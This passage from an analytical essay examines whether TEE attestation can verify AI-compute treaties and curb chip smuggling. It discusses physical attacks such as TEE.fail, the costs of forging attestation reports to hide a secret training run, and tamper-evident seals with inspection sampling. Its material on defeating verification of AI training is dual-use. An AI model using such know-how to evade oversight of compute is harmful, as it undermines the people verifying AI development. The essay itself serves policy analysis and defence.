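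The vendors' technical documents support them on this, but many customers had reason to expect more protection. Goodin found that Nvidia had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Meta and Anthropic had made similar statements about TEEs. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin that physical access was "the entire point".

Intel told Goodin that complete protection would involve "significant trade-offs" in cost and that it was still looking for an acceptable balance. Its first TEEs could use stronger encryption because they protected at most 256 megabytes of memory, whereas a server may have to encrypt terabytes.

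Improvements since then have been partial. Intel recommends a setting on its two latest generations of server processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail affects both generations. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a different flaw that also required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* described the updates as an additional layer of defence and still classed the attack as out of scope. AMD can evidently fix some of these problems when it chooses to, though firmware updates can't change how a processor's memory encryption works.

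### Who has the machine

The vendors' position is reasonable for many cloud customers. A hospital that rents a server from a large provider can assume that the data center has guards and cameras, and that staff are not supposed to be alone with the hardware. The provider would also risk its business by attacking a customer. A TEE protects the hospital against hackers and dishonest administrators working remotely, who are probably the more common dangers. It protects less well against a government that orders the provider to attack its own machines, a possibility Goodin raises.

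The customer still has to know that the server is in such a building. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that users could not tell whether a server was in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". The researchers suggested adding location checks to attestation, but an extracted key could defeat those too, as it could for smuggled chips. Intel suggests that platform owners identify which certificates belong to their machines. WhatsApp does this with a list of authorised machines, which would expose a report from an unknown server. The customer then depends on the cloud company's reputation as well as the chip's signature.

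An inspector checking a treaty, by contrast, has to treat the data centre's owner as the suspect. The guards work for the owner, who can take a server to a laboratory and spend months attacking it without having to hide the work from staff. Rohlf (2024) adds that a government can acquire many chips to practise on. The inspector therefore has to plan first for an attack that would be a remote worry for the hospital.

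### The price per chip

Whether owners would bother depends partly on how the cost grows. If finding a method costs F, and applying it to each chip costs v, then forging reports for n chips costs

F + n × v

A software flaw shared by every chip makes v tiny. Tom's Hardware described one such flaw, which let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestation reports. If each chip instead has its own key that takes laboratory work to extract, v is large. The table uses invented prices of $5 million to find either method, with v at $10 for the shared flaw and $20,000 for the laboratory work.

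| Chips | Shared flaw, total | Per chip | Separate laboratory work, total | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5.0 million | $50,010 | $7 million | $70,000 |
| 1,000 | $5.0 million | $5,010 | $25 million | $25,000 |
| 10,000 | $5.1 million | $510 | $205 million | $20,500 |

A smuggler who makes $10,000 on each chip would profit from the shared flaw after about 500 chips, but would never profit from the laboratory work. Rohlf therefore argues that the cost of an attack must rise at least in proportion to the number of chips.

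That helps much less against a government. The hidden training run considered earlier needed only 100 of 10,000 GPUs, and forging their reports would cost $7 million in the laboratory. The GPUs themselves would cost $3 million at $30,000 each. Either sum would do little to deter a government that wanted a secret model badly enough to break a treaty.

An attack that has to be repeated on every server can also be cheap. The 10,000 GPUs would fit in 1,250 ordinary servers. Even if an owner had to buy a new $1,000 set of equipment for each server, the total would be $1.25 million, or about 0.4% of what the GPUs cost. This excludes the cost of skilled staff, but it suggests that today's server TEEs would add little to the cost of cheating.

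Unique keys make forgery harder only if someone checks for duplicates. An inspector who accepts any report with a valid signature could receive the same chip's report 100 times without noticing. With a register of all 10,000 chips, the inspector could ask them to answer at once and reject repeated keys. The owner would then have to forge a separate identity for every chip that was secretly doing something else.

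When a flaw affects every chip, the inspector faces Google's revocation problem on a larger scale. Rejecting the affected chips would leave an honest country unable to prove it was keeping the treaty, while accepting them would let a dishonest one cheat. Software updates may solve this if the flaw is in software. But Rohlf points out that updating is harder when the chips are in an adversary's hands, and an adversary might prefer to keep the flaw.

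### Seals instead of armour

Ansari recommends tamper-evident chips, on the model of nuclear safeguards. Such a chip may not stop an attack, as a tamper-proof chip is supposed to, but an inspector can see afterwards that someone opened it.

Part of the appeal is that the owner has to defeat the chip and also hide the damage from people who may arrive with better instruments than the designer had. Inspectors could start by sealing the servers that exist, without waiting years for new chips. They also don't need to examine everything. As with Shavit's snapshots, a random sample of 300 chips out of 10,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of 100 bad ones. But if inspectors recognise tampering only with probability q, their chance of finding a case is

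1 − (1 − 0.01q)³⁰⁰

This is about 78% if they recognise half the cases and 26% if they recognise one in ten. Four inspections a year would raise the 26% to about 70%, provided the evidence remained in place.

Goodin reports that TEE.fail's equipment did not have to stay connected after the attack, so an inspector who examined only the chip might see nothing unusual. The seal would have to cover the whole server, and repairs would break it. If technicians open 5% of the 1,250 servers each year, inspectors would find about 60 seals broken for innocent reasons, and a cheat could try to hide a few more among them. Inspectors could attend every repair or require the owner to film it, though either would add cost and intrusion.

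Another weakness is that inspectors may discover tampering too late. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and count material that is still there, but a finished training run may leave little more than a file that the owner can copy. If an inspector checks a seal in March and finds it broken in June, something may have happened in between, and the model may already be in use. Late detection can still deter a government that fears being caught, but only if the other parties are prepared to act on a broken seal.

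Seals also can't reveal a hidden weakness that was in the chip when it left the factory. An intact seal shows only that nobody has altered the chip since the inspector sealed it. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance. A seal on a declared server gives no information about undeclared ones.

### Where some forgery is tolerable

A bank that uses attestation to estimate the risk of fraud can tolerate leaked keys. If 1,000 fraudsters try to make transfers and 100 of them have forged attestations, the check still flags the other 900. The bank can also consider the amount, the recipient and the account's history. Its losses grow roughly with the number of forgeries, so it can decide how much to spend on preventing them.

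The risk of forgery is a reason to use attestation as one signal among several. A bank that always requires attestation will admit a fraudster who has a leaked key and refuse an honest customer whose phone runs GrapheneOS. Abusers can also get through without forgery when one phone supplies valid attestations for a whole network of bots, as in the dispute over Google's browser proposal.

Checks against chip smuggling can also work despite some forgery, because they only have to make smuggling less profitable and give investigators leads. A smuggler who has to spend $20,000 to disguise a chip that would bring in $10,000 of profit will probably stop. A cheap forgery method that worked on every chip would remove most of this benefit until someone fixed the flaw, so the US government would still need inspectors and customer records.

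Private AI services are somewhere in between. A compromised server can expose someone's medical letter, and revoking the server's key won't make the letter private again. But servers in a guarded building are difficult to attack, and Apple's practice of spreading requests across many servers limits how much data one compromised server can expose. Most users are probably better protected than they would be by a promise alone, though a dissident whose government can give orders to the cloud provider should expect less protection.

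Even a small amount of forgery could defeat a treaty that relied on attestation alone. If 100 of a data centre's 10,000 GPUs sent false reports, those 100 could be the entire violation. The 9,900 honest reports would not reduce the harm, and would make the owner look trustworthy. Attestation could still be useful alongside inspectors, power probes and records of what enters and leaves the data centre, because the owner would then have to make the forged reports agree with measurements from instruments the owner doesn't control.
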